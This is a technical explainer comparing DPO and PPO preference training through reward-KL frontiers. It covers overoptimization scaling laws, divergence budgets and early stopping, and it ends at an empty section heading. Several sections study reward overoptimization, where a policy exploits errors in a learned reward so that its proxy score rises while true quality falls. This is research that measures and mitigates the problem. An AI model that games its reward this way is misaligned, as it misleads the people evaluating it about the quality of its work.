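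The missing term is zero at the start of each update and grows as the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch. PPO keeps the term small by limiting each update, so it has little effect on a logged KL curve.

DPO training generates no responses to reuse, so someone has to add the measurement to the training script or run it on saved checkpoints. Sampling 400 responses of 300 tokens produces 120,000 tokens, while one pass over HelpSteer3's 36,299 pairs, at the same average length, processes about 22 million. Measuring ten times during that pass would add about 5% to the number of tokens, though generating a token is slower than scoring one.

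## Comparing DPO with PPO-based RLHF by reward and KL divergence

A model can usually get a higher reward by moving further from its reference policy, at least up to a point, so one method can beat another on reward simply by moving further. Rafailov and colleagues warn that a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL divergence is not necessarily an improvement. A fair test compares the two methods' rewards at the same measured KL divergence.

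Giving DPO and PPO the same KL coefficient does not give them the same KL divergence. The two coefficients are usually on different reward scales, and DPO's divergence also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Even within DPO, the same values of beta can lead to very different divergences. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, ran the same sweep of beta on 7,500 and 10,000 preference pairs, and the divergence was about ten times as large with the bigger dataset.

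### The best possible curve

The reward-KL frontier is the highest average reward that any policy can reach at each level of KL divergence. Researchers also use "frontier" for the upper edge of one method's results, so this section calls the best possible curve the ideal frontier.

An exact solution of the RLHF objective always lies on the ideal frontier. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy for some lambda, with divergence $K^*$, and let $\pi$ be any other policy, with divergence $K$. Since $\pi^*$ maximizes reward minus lambda times divergence,

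$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \lambda K^* \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda K \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] + \lambda\,(K - K^*)$$

If $K$ is no larger than $K^*$, the other policy's reward cannot be higher than that of $\pi^*$. Solving the objective for every lambda from very large to very small therefore traces the whole frontier. By the same inequality, every policy lies on or below a straight line of slope lambda through the point for $\pi^*$. Lambda is thus the slope of the frontier at that point, or the extra reward per additional nat of KL.

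The earlier example with two responses, rewards of 1 and 0, and a uniform reference policy gives three points on the curve:

| Lambda (slope) | KL (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

The curve starts at the reference policy, with a reward of 0.5 and no divergence, and ends at a reward of 1 and 0.69 nats. It climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Near the reference policy, the divergence of the optimal policy is about $\mathrm{Var}(r)/2\lambda^2$ and its gain in reward is about $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\lambda$, where the variance is over the reference policy's responses. Eliminating lambda gives

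$$\text{gain in reward} \approx \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\,K}$$

so doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence.

A real policy falls below the ideal frontier when it changes in ways that don't increase its reward. Suppose answer A has two wordings, which the reference policy uses equally often, and the tuned model writes A 73% of the time but always in the same wording. Its reward is still 0.73, but its divergence is 0.62 nats instead of 0.11. At about that divergence, the ideal frontier reaches a reward of 0.98.

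Researchers cannot compute the ideal frontier for a language model because that requires the normalizing constant $Z(x)$. They instead train models with each method at several settings, measure each model's reward and KL divergence, and compare the resulting points.

### The sentiment experiment in the original DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues made such a plot in 2023 for the task of writing positive film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews to get the reference policy, then sampled four continuations from it for each of 25,000 review openings of 2 to 8 tokens. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and each set of four gave six preference pairs. The classifier also supplied the reward for the plot, so the true reward was known exactly.

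Three versions of PPO competed with DPO. One used a reward model trained on the preference pairs. The other two received the classifier's scores directly, one with the default settings of the TRL library and one with normalized rewards, batches of 1,024 samples and further tuning. Rafailov and colleagues varied each method's own setting for how far the model may move:

- DPO ran at the four betas given earlier, from 0.05 to 5.
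- PPO ran at target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12.
- Unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting, ran at four values of its own coefficient.
- Plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses ran with different random seeds.

The sweep had 22 runs. At each checkpoint they measured the average reward and the KL divergence per response. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even the PPO runs trained on the classifier's own scores. They concluded that DPO's trade-off "strictly dominates" PPO's.

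The comparison with those PPO runs is the most informative because they were trained on the same reward that the plot shows. If PPO had solved its objective exactly, its points would have been on the ideal frontier, and DPO could at best have matched them. Shifting or rescaling the rewards does not change this. DPO's lead therefore means that PPO fell short of its optimum. The experiment is good evidence that PPO is hard to run well and that DPO can work well without much tuning, but it is weak evidence that DPO has the better frontier when both methods train well.

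Other features of the experiment favored DPO:

- The reference policy wrote every response in the dataset, so the coverage was about as good as a DPO run can get.
- The classifier labeled the pairs without noise or inconsistency.
- The PPO targets of 3 to 12 nats per response are small, and DPO's penalty on margins tracks the KL divergence best close to the reference policy.

The sweep was also small, with 22 runs in total. DPO, unlikelihood training and the three PPO versions had four settings each, which accounts for 20 of the runs, so each DPO and PPO setting was tried only once.

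Rafailov and colleagues did not plot the KL divergence for larger tasks. When summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature. These win rates don't measure how far either model had moved from the reference model.

### Online and offline training at equal divergence

DPO and PPO differ in their loss, in whether they use a separate reward model, and in where their training responses come from. DPO trains offline, on a fixed dataset, while PPO trains online, on responses sampled from the current model. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of sampling in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. PPO cannot run on a fixed dataset, so they trained models both ways with the IPO loss, which works with either kind of data.

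They needed a known true preference, so they built one:

1. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human judgments and used its choices as the truth.
2. The golden model relabeled all the pairs in the dataset.
3. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabeled pairs.
4. For the online runs, they first trained a separate 770-million-parameter preference model on the same pairs. The policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, the smaller preference model picked the winner, and the IPO loss updated the policy.
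5. The golden model compared each trained policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong policy. The win rate was the measure of quality.

They estimated the KL divergence on 256 prompts by sampling one response to each and summing the exact next-token divergences. (The formula for the KL in the main text has its ratio upside down, but the estimator in the appendix is right.)

The four datasets covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena, a collection of side-by-side chatbot comparisons. Quality first rose and then fell on all four as the KL divergence grew. Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same divergence, and its best win rate was higher on every dataset. The gap was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two.

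Tuning mostly favored the offline runs. The online results came from a single configuration (4,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a beta of 0.1), while the offline results pooled runs across three learning rates, three betas and two training lengths. However, the online configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on summarization, one of the two tasks with the largest gap. Tang and colleagues did not tune it on the other datasets.

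The beta in this study is the IPO coefficient. The loss in the main text has a target margin of $\beta/2$, which would grow with beta, yet the text describes a larger beta as stronger regularization. The appendix gives the target as $1/(2\beta)$, which agrees with that description and with the IPO loss given earlier.

They then tested several explanations for the gap, starting with the wider range of responses seen in online training. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained offline on them. This gave the offline run the same coverage, but results hardly improved except on Chat Arena, where they came close to the online results. With only light shuffling, performance stayed at the online level, so the order of the responses appears to matter. Responses typical of the model late in the online run are far from typical of the model at the start of an offline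 run.

Better responses did not help either. When both responses in each pair came from a strong online policy, the offline model was only slightly better than the reference policy. Performance did improve when at least one response in each pair came from the reference policy, as in DPO's training data for the sentiment experiment.

Increasing the policy size to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly. Replacing IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better of the two responses still left a gap on most tasks, so the contrast between preferred and rejected responses cannot fully explain it.

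An exactly optimal policy's log-ratios would rank any two responses to a prompt correctly. Tang and colleagues used each trained policy's log-ratios to rank pairs of its own samples and compared the rankings with the golden model's. No policy, online or offline, did significantly better than chance, and they conclude that all of their policies were probably far from optimal. Online training gave the better curve of reward against KL divergence, but both curves were probably below the ideal frontier.

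The offline penalty may partly cause the gap. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes that offline methods achieve less reward at a given KL divergence because they regularize on responses that the current model would not generate. The shuffling experiment supports this hypothesis only indirectly.

The study shows that training on fresh samples can give a better trade-off than training on a fixed dataset, but not that PPO beats DPO. PPO has its own difficulties, such as learning a value function to estimate future reward, which the IPO loss avoids. Tang and colleagues expect the results to carry over to DPO because earlier experiments with the IPO and DPO losses gave similar trade-offs.

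### PPO against DPO at equal coefficients

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods directly and found that PPO performed better on dialogue, safety and programming tasks. Both methods used a KL coefficient of 0.1. The paper also tested an iterated form of DPO. In each round, the current model writes new responses, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and the latest model becomes the reference policy for the next round.

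| Task and measure | Reference policy | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory programming problems solved in five tries | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
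| CodeContest, competition problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue and safety models had 7 billion parameters, and the programming models had 34 billion. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's on 42 of 100 queries, preferred DPO's on 30 and called the rest ties. PPO's lead of 12 queries has a standard error of about 8, so it is weak evidence on its own. Similarly, human judges preferred PPO's answer 45% of the time and DPO's 29%.

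The paper reports no KL divergence for any of these models, so the results cannot go on a reward-KL plot. PPO may have moved further from the reference policy than DPO, or less far. Xu and colleagues did vary the coefficient on dialogue:

| Coefficient | PPO score | DPO score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | not applicable |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.609 |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.611 |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 0.597 |

The worst PPO score is higher than the best DPO score, so choosing a different coefficient within this range would not reverse the ranking. But the range spans only a factor of four, compared with a factor of 100 for the betas in the sentiment experiment. PPO also scored 0.705 with no KL penalty, but that score doesn't show how far the model had diverged from the reference model.

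One of their PPO techniques makes the divergence even harder to guess. They update the reference policy slowly, as a moving average of the trained model's parameters, because a fixed reference might hold the model too close to where it started. Since the penalty applies to the distance from this moving reference, a model can drift far from the original reference policy while the penalty stays small at every step.

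PPO had more information than DPO on the programming tasks. Its reward was 10 for a program that passed all its tests and 0 otherwise, so it could learn from the test results of every program it wrote. On CodeContest, DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, which its own reference policy had not written. After one pass over the data, its output included many meaningless fragments of code, and none of its programs passed. The model seems to have moved far from its reference policy, but without a measured KL divergence the distance is unknown.

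The source of the preference data seems to explain much of the difference between this study and the sentiment experiment. On APPS, Xu and colleagues trained DPO from two 13-billion-parameter reference policies, a pretrained model and a version fine-tuned to be closer to the preference data. DPO's average success rate was 0.24% from the pretrained model and 12.8% from the fine-tuned one, while PPO's success rates were 13.8% and 15.1%. In the sentiment experiment, the preference data came from the reference policy itself, which is the most favorable case for DPO.

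The effect of missing data also appeared in a small synthetic problem with eight prompts and eight responses. For one response missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

PPO's results depend heavily on its implementation. On the introductory APPS problems, PPO with a batch size of 64 lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages (the estimates of how much better each sampled response was than expected) brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and the moving reference policy added another 2.1 points. A weak PPO baseline can therefore make an alternative look better than it is. On HH-RLHF, Rafailov and colleagues tested a published PPO model instead of training their own, and found no prompt or temperature at which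 it beat an untuned base model. Xu and colleagues trained a PPO model on the same data, and it beat DPO.

Batch size does not explain the sentiment result, though, because the tuned PPO runs in that experiment used batches of 1,024, twice Xu and colleagues' default. Why those runs fell below DPO remains unclear.

### Newer frontier plots

Since 2024, researchers have used reward-KL plots mainly to compare close relatives. The offset paper is an early example. Its method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the scaled margin inside the DPO loss:

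$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta - \Delta_r\big), \qquad \Delta_r = \alpha\,\log\big(\text{score}(y_w) - \text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

Amini and colleagues say the offset requires a larger margin when one response is much better than the other. The logarithm makes the offset negative when the two scores differ by less than 1. On their sentiment scale, which runs from 0 to 2, two positive reviews with scores 0.01 apart get an offset of −4.6, and the gradient on that pair starts at about 2% of its size under DPO. For a pair with the largest possible difference, the gradient starts a third larger than under DPO. ODPO therefore learns little from near-ties, which may be why it needs less divergence for the same reward.

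They tested this on the film-review task at 14 values of beta, sampling twice from each trained model, for 28 points per method. They then counted how many of each method's points were in the Pareto set, the points that no other point beats on both reward and divergence.

| Task | Preference pairs | Share of the Pareto set from ODPO |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 5,000 | 100% |
| Positive film reviews | 7,500 | 66% |
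| Positive film reviews | 10,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text | 8,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text | 9,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text | 10,000 | 57% |

The shares of Pareto points show which method wins more often but not by how much. A Pareto set can be small, so 66% could mean two points out of three. A method can also collect Pareto points at divergences where the other method has no runs. The plots are more useful because they show how far apart the methods are. In a separate test of offset formulas with 5,000 pairs, models with the logarithm in the offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at 0.4 nats, while models without it needed about 1 nat to reach the same reward.

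*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares two online methods, PPO and one that learns a value for each possible next token. It varies the KL coefficient and plots the final models by reward-model score and divergence from the reference policy, for Reddit summarization and for HH-RLHF. The two methods performed very similarly, and the paper attributes most of the visible differences to noise, so small gaps between such curves may not reflect real differences.

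*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports a clearer win for its method, DAR, over other online methods on three datasets. DAR pulls the policy toward a mixture of the reference policy and the current policy, a recent copy of the model being trained. However, the plot shows a weighted average of DAR's divergences from these two policies. With equal weights, a model 20 nats from the reference policy and 1 nat from the recent copy would appear at 10.5 nats. If the competing methods appear at their full divergence from the reference policy, part of DAR's lead comes from this difference in how divergence is measured.

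None of these newer plots shows DPO and PPO on the same axes. The best evidence at equal divergence still comes from two experiments, both with models of at most 11 billion parameters. The 2024 comparison of online and offline IPO favors online training, and the sentiment experiment favors DPO over a PPO baseline that had not reached its optimum. These results suggest that DPO can match or beat an average PPO implementation when the reference policy wrote the preference data, and that online training probably has the better reward-KL frontier when other models wrote it. A proper test would require tuned PPO and DPO runs on the same preference data, with divergence measured from the same reference policy.

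### Reading a reward-KL plot

A few checks catch most of the problems in such plots:

- Find out whose reward is on the vertical axis. If it is the score that one method trained on, that method has an advantage, and its curve can keep rising after true quality has started to fall. An independent judge is better. A win rate is also an average over responses, so it has an ideal frontier of its own, but a policy that is optimal for one judge can lie below the frontier for another.
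- Check which KL the horizontal axis shows. It should be the divergence from the original reference policy, measured by the procedure in the previous section. The untrained reference policy should sit at zero. Plots for models of different sizes usually have different reference policies, so their divergences are not comparable.
- See whether the points are final models or checkpoints from throughout training. Pooling checkpoints is reasonable, since a team can stop a run wherever it likes, but the method with more points gets a higher upper edge by luck. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points of win rate, the best of 10 equally good checkpoints will look about 3 points too good on average, and the best of 100 about 5.
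- Count the training runs behind each setting. Sampling twice from one trained model, as in the offset experiments, reduces measurement noise but says nothing about how much a second training run would differ.
- Compare the curves only where their ranges of divergence overlap. If DPO's points lie between 20 and 60 nats and PPO's between 2 and 10, the plot cannot say which method is better at any single divergence. More runs at a higher DPO beta or a lower PPO lambda may close the gap, provided that the measured divergence actually moves into the missing range.

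## Judging how much divergence a model can take before quality falls

A model trained on preferences usually improves at first as it moves away from its reference policy. If it moves far enough, its answers get worse even though the learned reward keeps rising, because the policy exploits errors in that reward. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

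### Gold and proxy reward models

Finding the divergence at which quality starts to fall requires measuring true quality at many levels of divergence, which would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded the gold score as the KL divergence grew.

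They optimized with PPO, using no KL penalty in most runs, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-$n$ has a known divergence of $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, or 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$.

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted to each experiment, Gao and colleagues describe the gain in gold score over the reference policy as

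$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

They chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to 10 nats.

Setting the derivative of the PPO formula to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$. Let $u = d/d^*$. Substituting gives a gain of $u(1-\log u)$ as a fraction of the peak gain, and the same steps give $u(2-u)$ for the best-of-$n$ formula. The constants $a$ and $b$ drop out, so each formula predicts how much a team loses by stopping at the wrong divergence:

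| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, PPO formula | Share of peak gain, best-of-$n$ formula |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

Under both formulas, stopping at half the peak divergence costs less than going to double.

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made the run settle earlier, much like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on hyperparameters. Policy size also mattered little, since the gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The proxy reward model's training data mattered more, as proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and more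 data generally gave higher gold scores.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained language models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each size of model for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs with each of three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) at each of seven values of beta, for a total of 63 runs. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, at checkpoints during each run and at the end.

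For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. A win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 points, so a single dip is weak evidence, but the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes. It also appeared in Gemma-2-2B models trained on human judgments of dialogue.

The PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so we cannot tell from these data which column of the table above applies to DPO. The formula is also unreliable near the reference policy, because it starts from zero while a model with only supervised fine-tuning already wins some comparisons.

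*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* fitted the same curve to win rates on summarization. Over two epochs, its method settled at a $d$ of about 5.5, or 30 nats per response, which the paper describes as similar to stopping early to avoid overoptimization. The number would differ for another model or summary length.

The decline can begin early. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, runs that allowed a large divergence did best after a quarter of the epoch, and their win rates then fell as the KL divergence kept rising. At their batch size of 128, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Someone who evaluated only the final model would have missed the best one. (A caption in the appendix associates the early decline with a "low KL budget", which contradicts the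 main text and fits the other results less well.)

Standard training logs would not have revealed the decline. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was much related to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models both fitted the data better and wrote better summaries. The log-probability of preferred responses is not a simple warning sign either, because it also falls while the win rate is improving. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of its average fall on held-out data and again found a hump, with the win rate declining only when the fall was large.

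Model size mattered more than it had in Gao and colleagues' experiments with gold and proxy reward models. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, changing the policy's size left the reward model unchanged. A DPO policy supplies its own implicit reward, so a smaller policy probably also learns a worse reward. This may explain the difference, though no experiment has separated the effect of policy size from that of reward quality.

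Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to the coverage problem described earlier. They illustrated this by training a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference pair. With all three losses, the network gave a large share of the probability to a few paths that were not in the pair. The results were similar at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

### Beta and stopping time as two ways to the same point

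Tang and colleagues also found that win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew in the summarization experiment described earlier, where the 11-billion-parameter model that supplied the labels also judged the results. They pooled checkpoints from all values of beta and all stages of training. The six losses they tried gave similar curves, which peaked at similar win rates and KL divergences.

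Over a whole run, DPO performed best at a beta of about 1, between the extremes of 0.01 and 100 described earlier. But the 90th percentile of the win rates at each beta, used as an estimate of the best a run could do, peaked near 10 for most losses, including DPO, and near 1 for the two squared losses. A separate test trained on the dataset's original labels and used PaLM 2, a Google model, to compare the summaries with the reference policy's. All the losses then did best at betas between about 0.1 and 1, and win rates dropped quickly at larger values. The best beta for DPO on the same summarization task therefore ranged over two orders of magnitude, depending on the labels, the judge and the statistic.

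Realized divergence was a better guide to quality than beta. Runs at different betas can reach the same divergence by training for different numbers of steps, and their quality there is about the same. Beta and training steps are only partly interchangeable, because a high beta can leave a model short of the quality peak when training ends, and a low beta can take it past the peak between two checkpoints. Within those limits, a team can choose whichever combination gives it the most usable checkpoints near the peak.

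This makes a KL target more useful than a target beta, but a team has to measure to find the right value, because published peaks depend on model size, response length, the data and the judge. A reasonable search would train at two or three betas several-fold apart and save checkpoints often, especially in the first quarter of the first epoch. One would then measure each checkpoint's KL divergence on fresh samples and its quality with a judge not used in training, and plot quality against the square root of the divergence. If the peak is broad or noisy, the table above is a reason to choose a checkpoint on the lower-divergence side. Later runs on similar data can then stop when they reach that divergence.

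### How the budget grows with the number of comparisons

A larger preference dataset should support a larger move from the reference policy, because the learned reward has fewer errors to exploit. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) concludes that the divergence budget, the most KL divergence a policy may use, should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

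Their model is deliberately simple. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability $p$, independently of the others. The dataset contains $M$ comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt, and the reference policy also ignores rewards. A tuned policy sees the comparisons and the suitable responses, then picks one response, with an average KL divergence of at most $K$ from the reference policy. Its expected gain $G$ over the average reward satisfies

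$$G \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The term with $K$ comes from a standard inequality. For any function $f$ of the response, its average under the tuned policy is at most $K$ plus the log of the average of $e^f$ under the reference policy. Taking $f = t(r-\mu)$ for a positive number $t$, and using the fact that rewards are normal, gives

$$G \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

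This is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The ideal frontier in the previous section has the same form near the reference policy.

The term with $M$ comes from counting the responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about the other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ draws from a normal distribution, which is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean.

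Once $K$ reaches $\log(1+2pM)$, a larger divergence cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise that threshold by 2.3 nats, and twice as many raise it by 0.7. If every response suits every prompt, the threshold is 9.9 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 12.2 nats for 100,000. That tenfold increase in comparisons raises the highest possible gain by only 11%.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that some datasets and policies achieve gains of the same order, with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of the data term. The two expressions can differ widely at realistic sizes. With $p = 0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, the upper one is 7.6 nats and the lower one is 1.5. The result describes how a budget should grow, but it is too loose to determine the budget's size.

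The main weakness is the assumption that rewards are independent. Under this assumption, comparing two responses gives no information about any third response, whereas a real reward model generalizes from the responses it was trained on to similar ones. The parameter $p$ only roughly models generalization between prompts. The theorem also predicts a plateau at large divergences rather than a fall in quality. A fall requires a learned reward that is wrong about some responses, which this bound does not describe.

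Their experiments support the logarithmic growth, at least for the height of the peak. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of those pairs. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-$n$ or by reweighting a fixed pool of responses, and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a fit to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ did. This is strong evidence that the peak grows slowly with $M$, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

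They fitted the height of the peak, but they trained no policies and did not test whether the KL divergence at the peak grows as it should under the theory. Best-of-$n$ with their largest $n$, 8,192, has a divergence of only 8 nats, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain. A budget in nats derived from best-of-$n$ would probably be too small for a DPO run.

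The slow growth still matters for DPO because keeping beta fixed while the dataset grows can raise the divergence far more than the new comparisons justify. In the offset experiments from the previous section, increasing the dataset from 7,500 to 10,000 pairs at the same betas raised the divergence about tenfold. By this analysis, the extra data would justify only about 0.3 nats more.

### Small divergences and large changes in behavior

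A model can stay within a small KL budget and still produce some responses vastly more often than its reference policy. The limit on this increase, mentioned earlier, follows from a short argument. Take one rare response, or one kind of response, to which the reference policy gives probability $q$ and the tuned model gives probability $p$. Treat all other responses as a single alternative. Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence, so the full divergence $K$ satisfies

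$$K \;\ge\; p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The last term is at least $(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is never below $-p$. Hence $p\log(p/q) \le K + p$, and dividing by $p$ gives

$$\frac{p}{q} \;\le\; e^{\,1+K/p}$$

The KL divergence only weakly limits how much more likely a rare response can become, because the limit grows exponentially with the divergence divided by the response's tuned probability $p$. At a divergence of 0.1 nats, a response that the tuned model writes 1% of the time can be up to about 60,000 times as likely as before. At 1 nat, the limit is about $10^{44}$, which is too large to matter in practice. A policy with a divergence of 0.1 nats comes close to the first limit if it copies the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise writes something that the reference would write once in 6 million tries. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability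 ratio instead of its logarithm, would be about 600 for this policy.

Removing a behavior can require even less divergence. Suppose the reference policy adds a safety warning to 20% of its answers, and the tuned model never adds one but keeps the same relative probabilities among the answers without a warning. Its divergence from the reference is $\log(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22 nats.

Averaging over prompts can also hide large changes. If a model is 50 nats from its reference on 1% of the prompts and identical to it on the rest, the reported divergence is 0.5 nats. Measuring the divergence separately for sensitive topics would reveal this if the test set contains enough prompts on each topic.

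### Equal divergence, different quality

Changes in style can add divergence without improving quality, as in the earlier example of one answer with two wordings. Changes in length can do the same. If two models differ by 0.1 nats per token, increasing the average length from 150 to 250 tokens adds 10 nats, whether or not the extra text is useful.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for this effect by fitting each model's log-ratios to the lengths of its own responses. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and more at small divergences than at large ones. Two models at the same KL divergence may therefore differ considerably in how much of that divergence comes from changes in response length. Adding a length penalty to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed its curve but did not remove the hump. The penalty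 gave higher win rates after correcting for length, but did worse than standard training at low divergences.

The quality gained per nat of KL also depends on the training method. Because PPO used so much more KL than best-of-$n$, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how strongly two methods have optimized. Methods closely related to DPO also differ. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues described earlier, the method that updates the reference policy during training moved models further from the original reference than DPO did, but at equal divergence its quality was lower than that of Lee and colleagues' own method.

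When two checkpoints have the same KL divergence but different quality, per-token log-ratios can help explain the gap. A model that has mostly learned a new opening phrase will have a few large log-ratios at the start of each response. One that has learned to write more will have many small log-ratios spread across longer responses, and a lower probability of stopping early. Neither pattern shows whether the content has improved, so a judge still has to compare the answers.

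## Limiting the divergence when beta does not

A team that has chosen a divergence limit can enforce it in several ways. Stopping the run at the limit takes a few hundred samples from the model at each checkpoint. Some changes to the DPO loss need no samples. A KL penalty on the model's own responses needs samples at every step, and replacing the training pairs needs samples and new labels.

A lower divergence at the end of a run does not by itself justify a method that needs more compute. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in PPO did no more than early stopping would have. The useful comparison is therefore between such a method and plain DPO stopped at the same divergence, but few experiments include it.

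### Stopping at a measured limit

Early stopping works with any loss, optimizer or beta. The training script saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, measures the KL divergence on fresh samples, and ends the run when the estimate exceeds the limit.

The interval between divergence measurements determines how far a run can overshoot its limit. In the summarization experiment by Song and colleagues, plain DPO moved a 1.4-billion-parameter model 44.9 nats from its reference in one pass over 92,900 pairs. With batches of 64, one pass takes about 1,450 steps, so the divergence grew by about 3 nats per 100 steps if the rate was steady. At that rate, measuring every 100 steps would keep the overshoot to about 3 nats, plus a sampling error of about 1 nat if each measurement uses 400 responses.

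Runs at a low beta need more closely spaced checkpoints. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. After one epoch, its summaries won 55.8% of comparisons with a baseline at a beta of 0.05, but 14.7% at a beta of 0.005, so the model trained at the lower beta had passed its best point long before the epoch ended.

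Early stopping limits how far the model diverges from the reference model but does not change what it learns before then. If the first 20 nats of divergence come from writing longer answers, a model stopped at 20 nats will still write longer answers. Stopping a run halfway also ends it while the learning rate is still high, which probably leaves the final weights noisier. Rerunning with a schedule that decays to zero at the chosen step would fix that, but it would also change the divergence, which would have to be measured again.

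### Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared one

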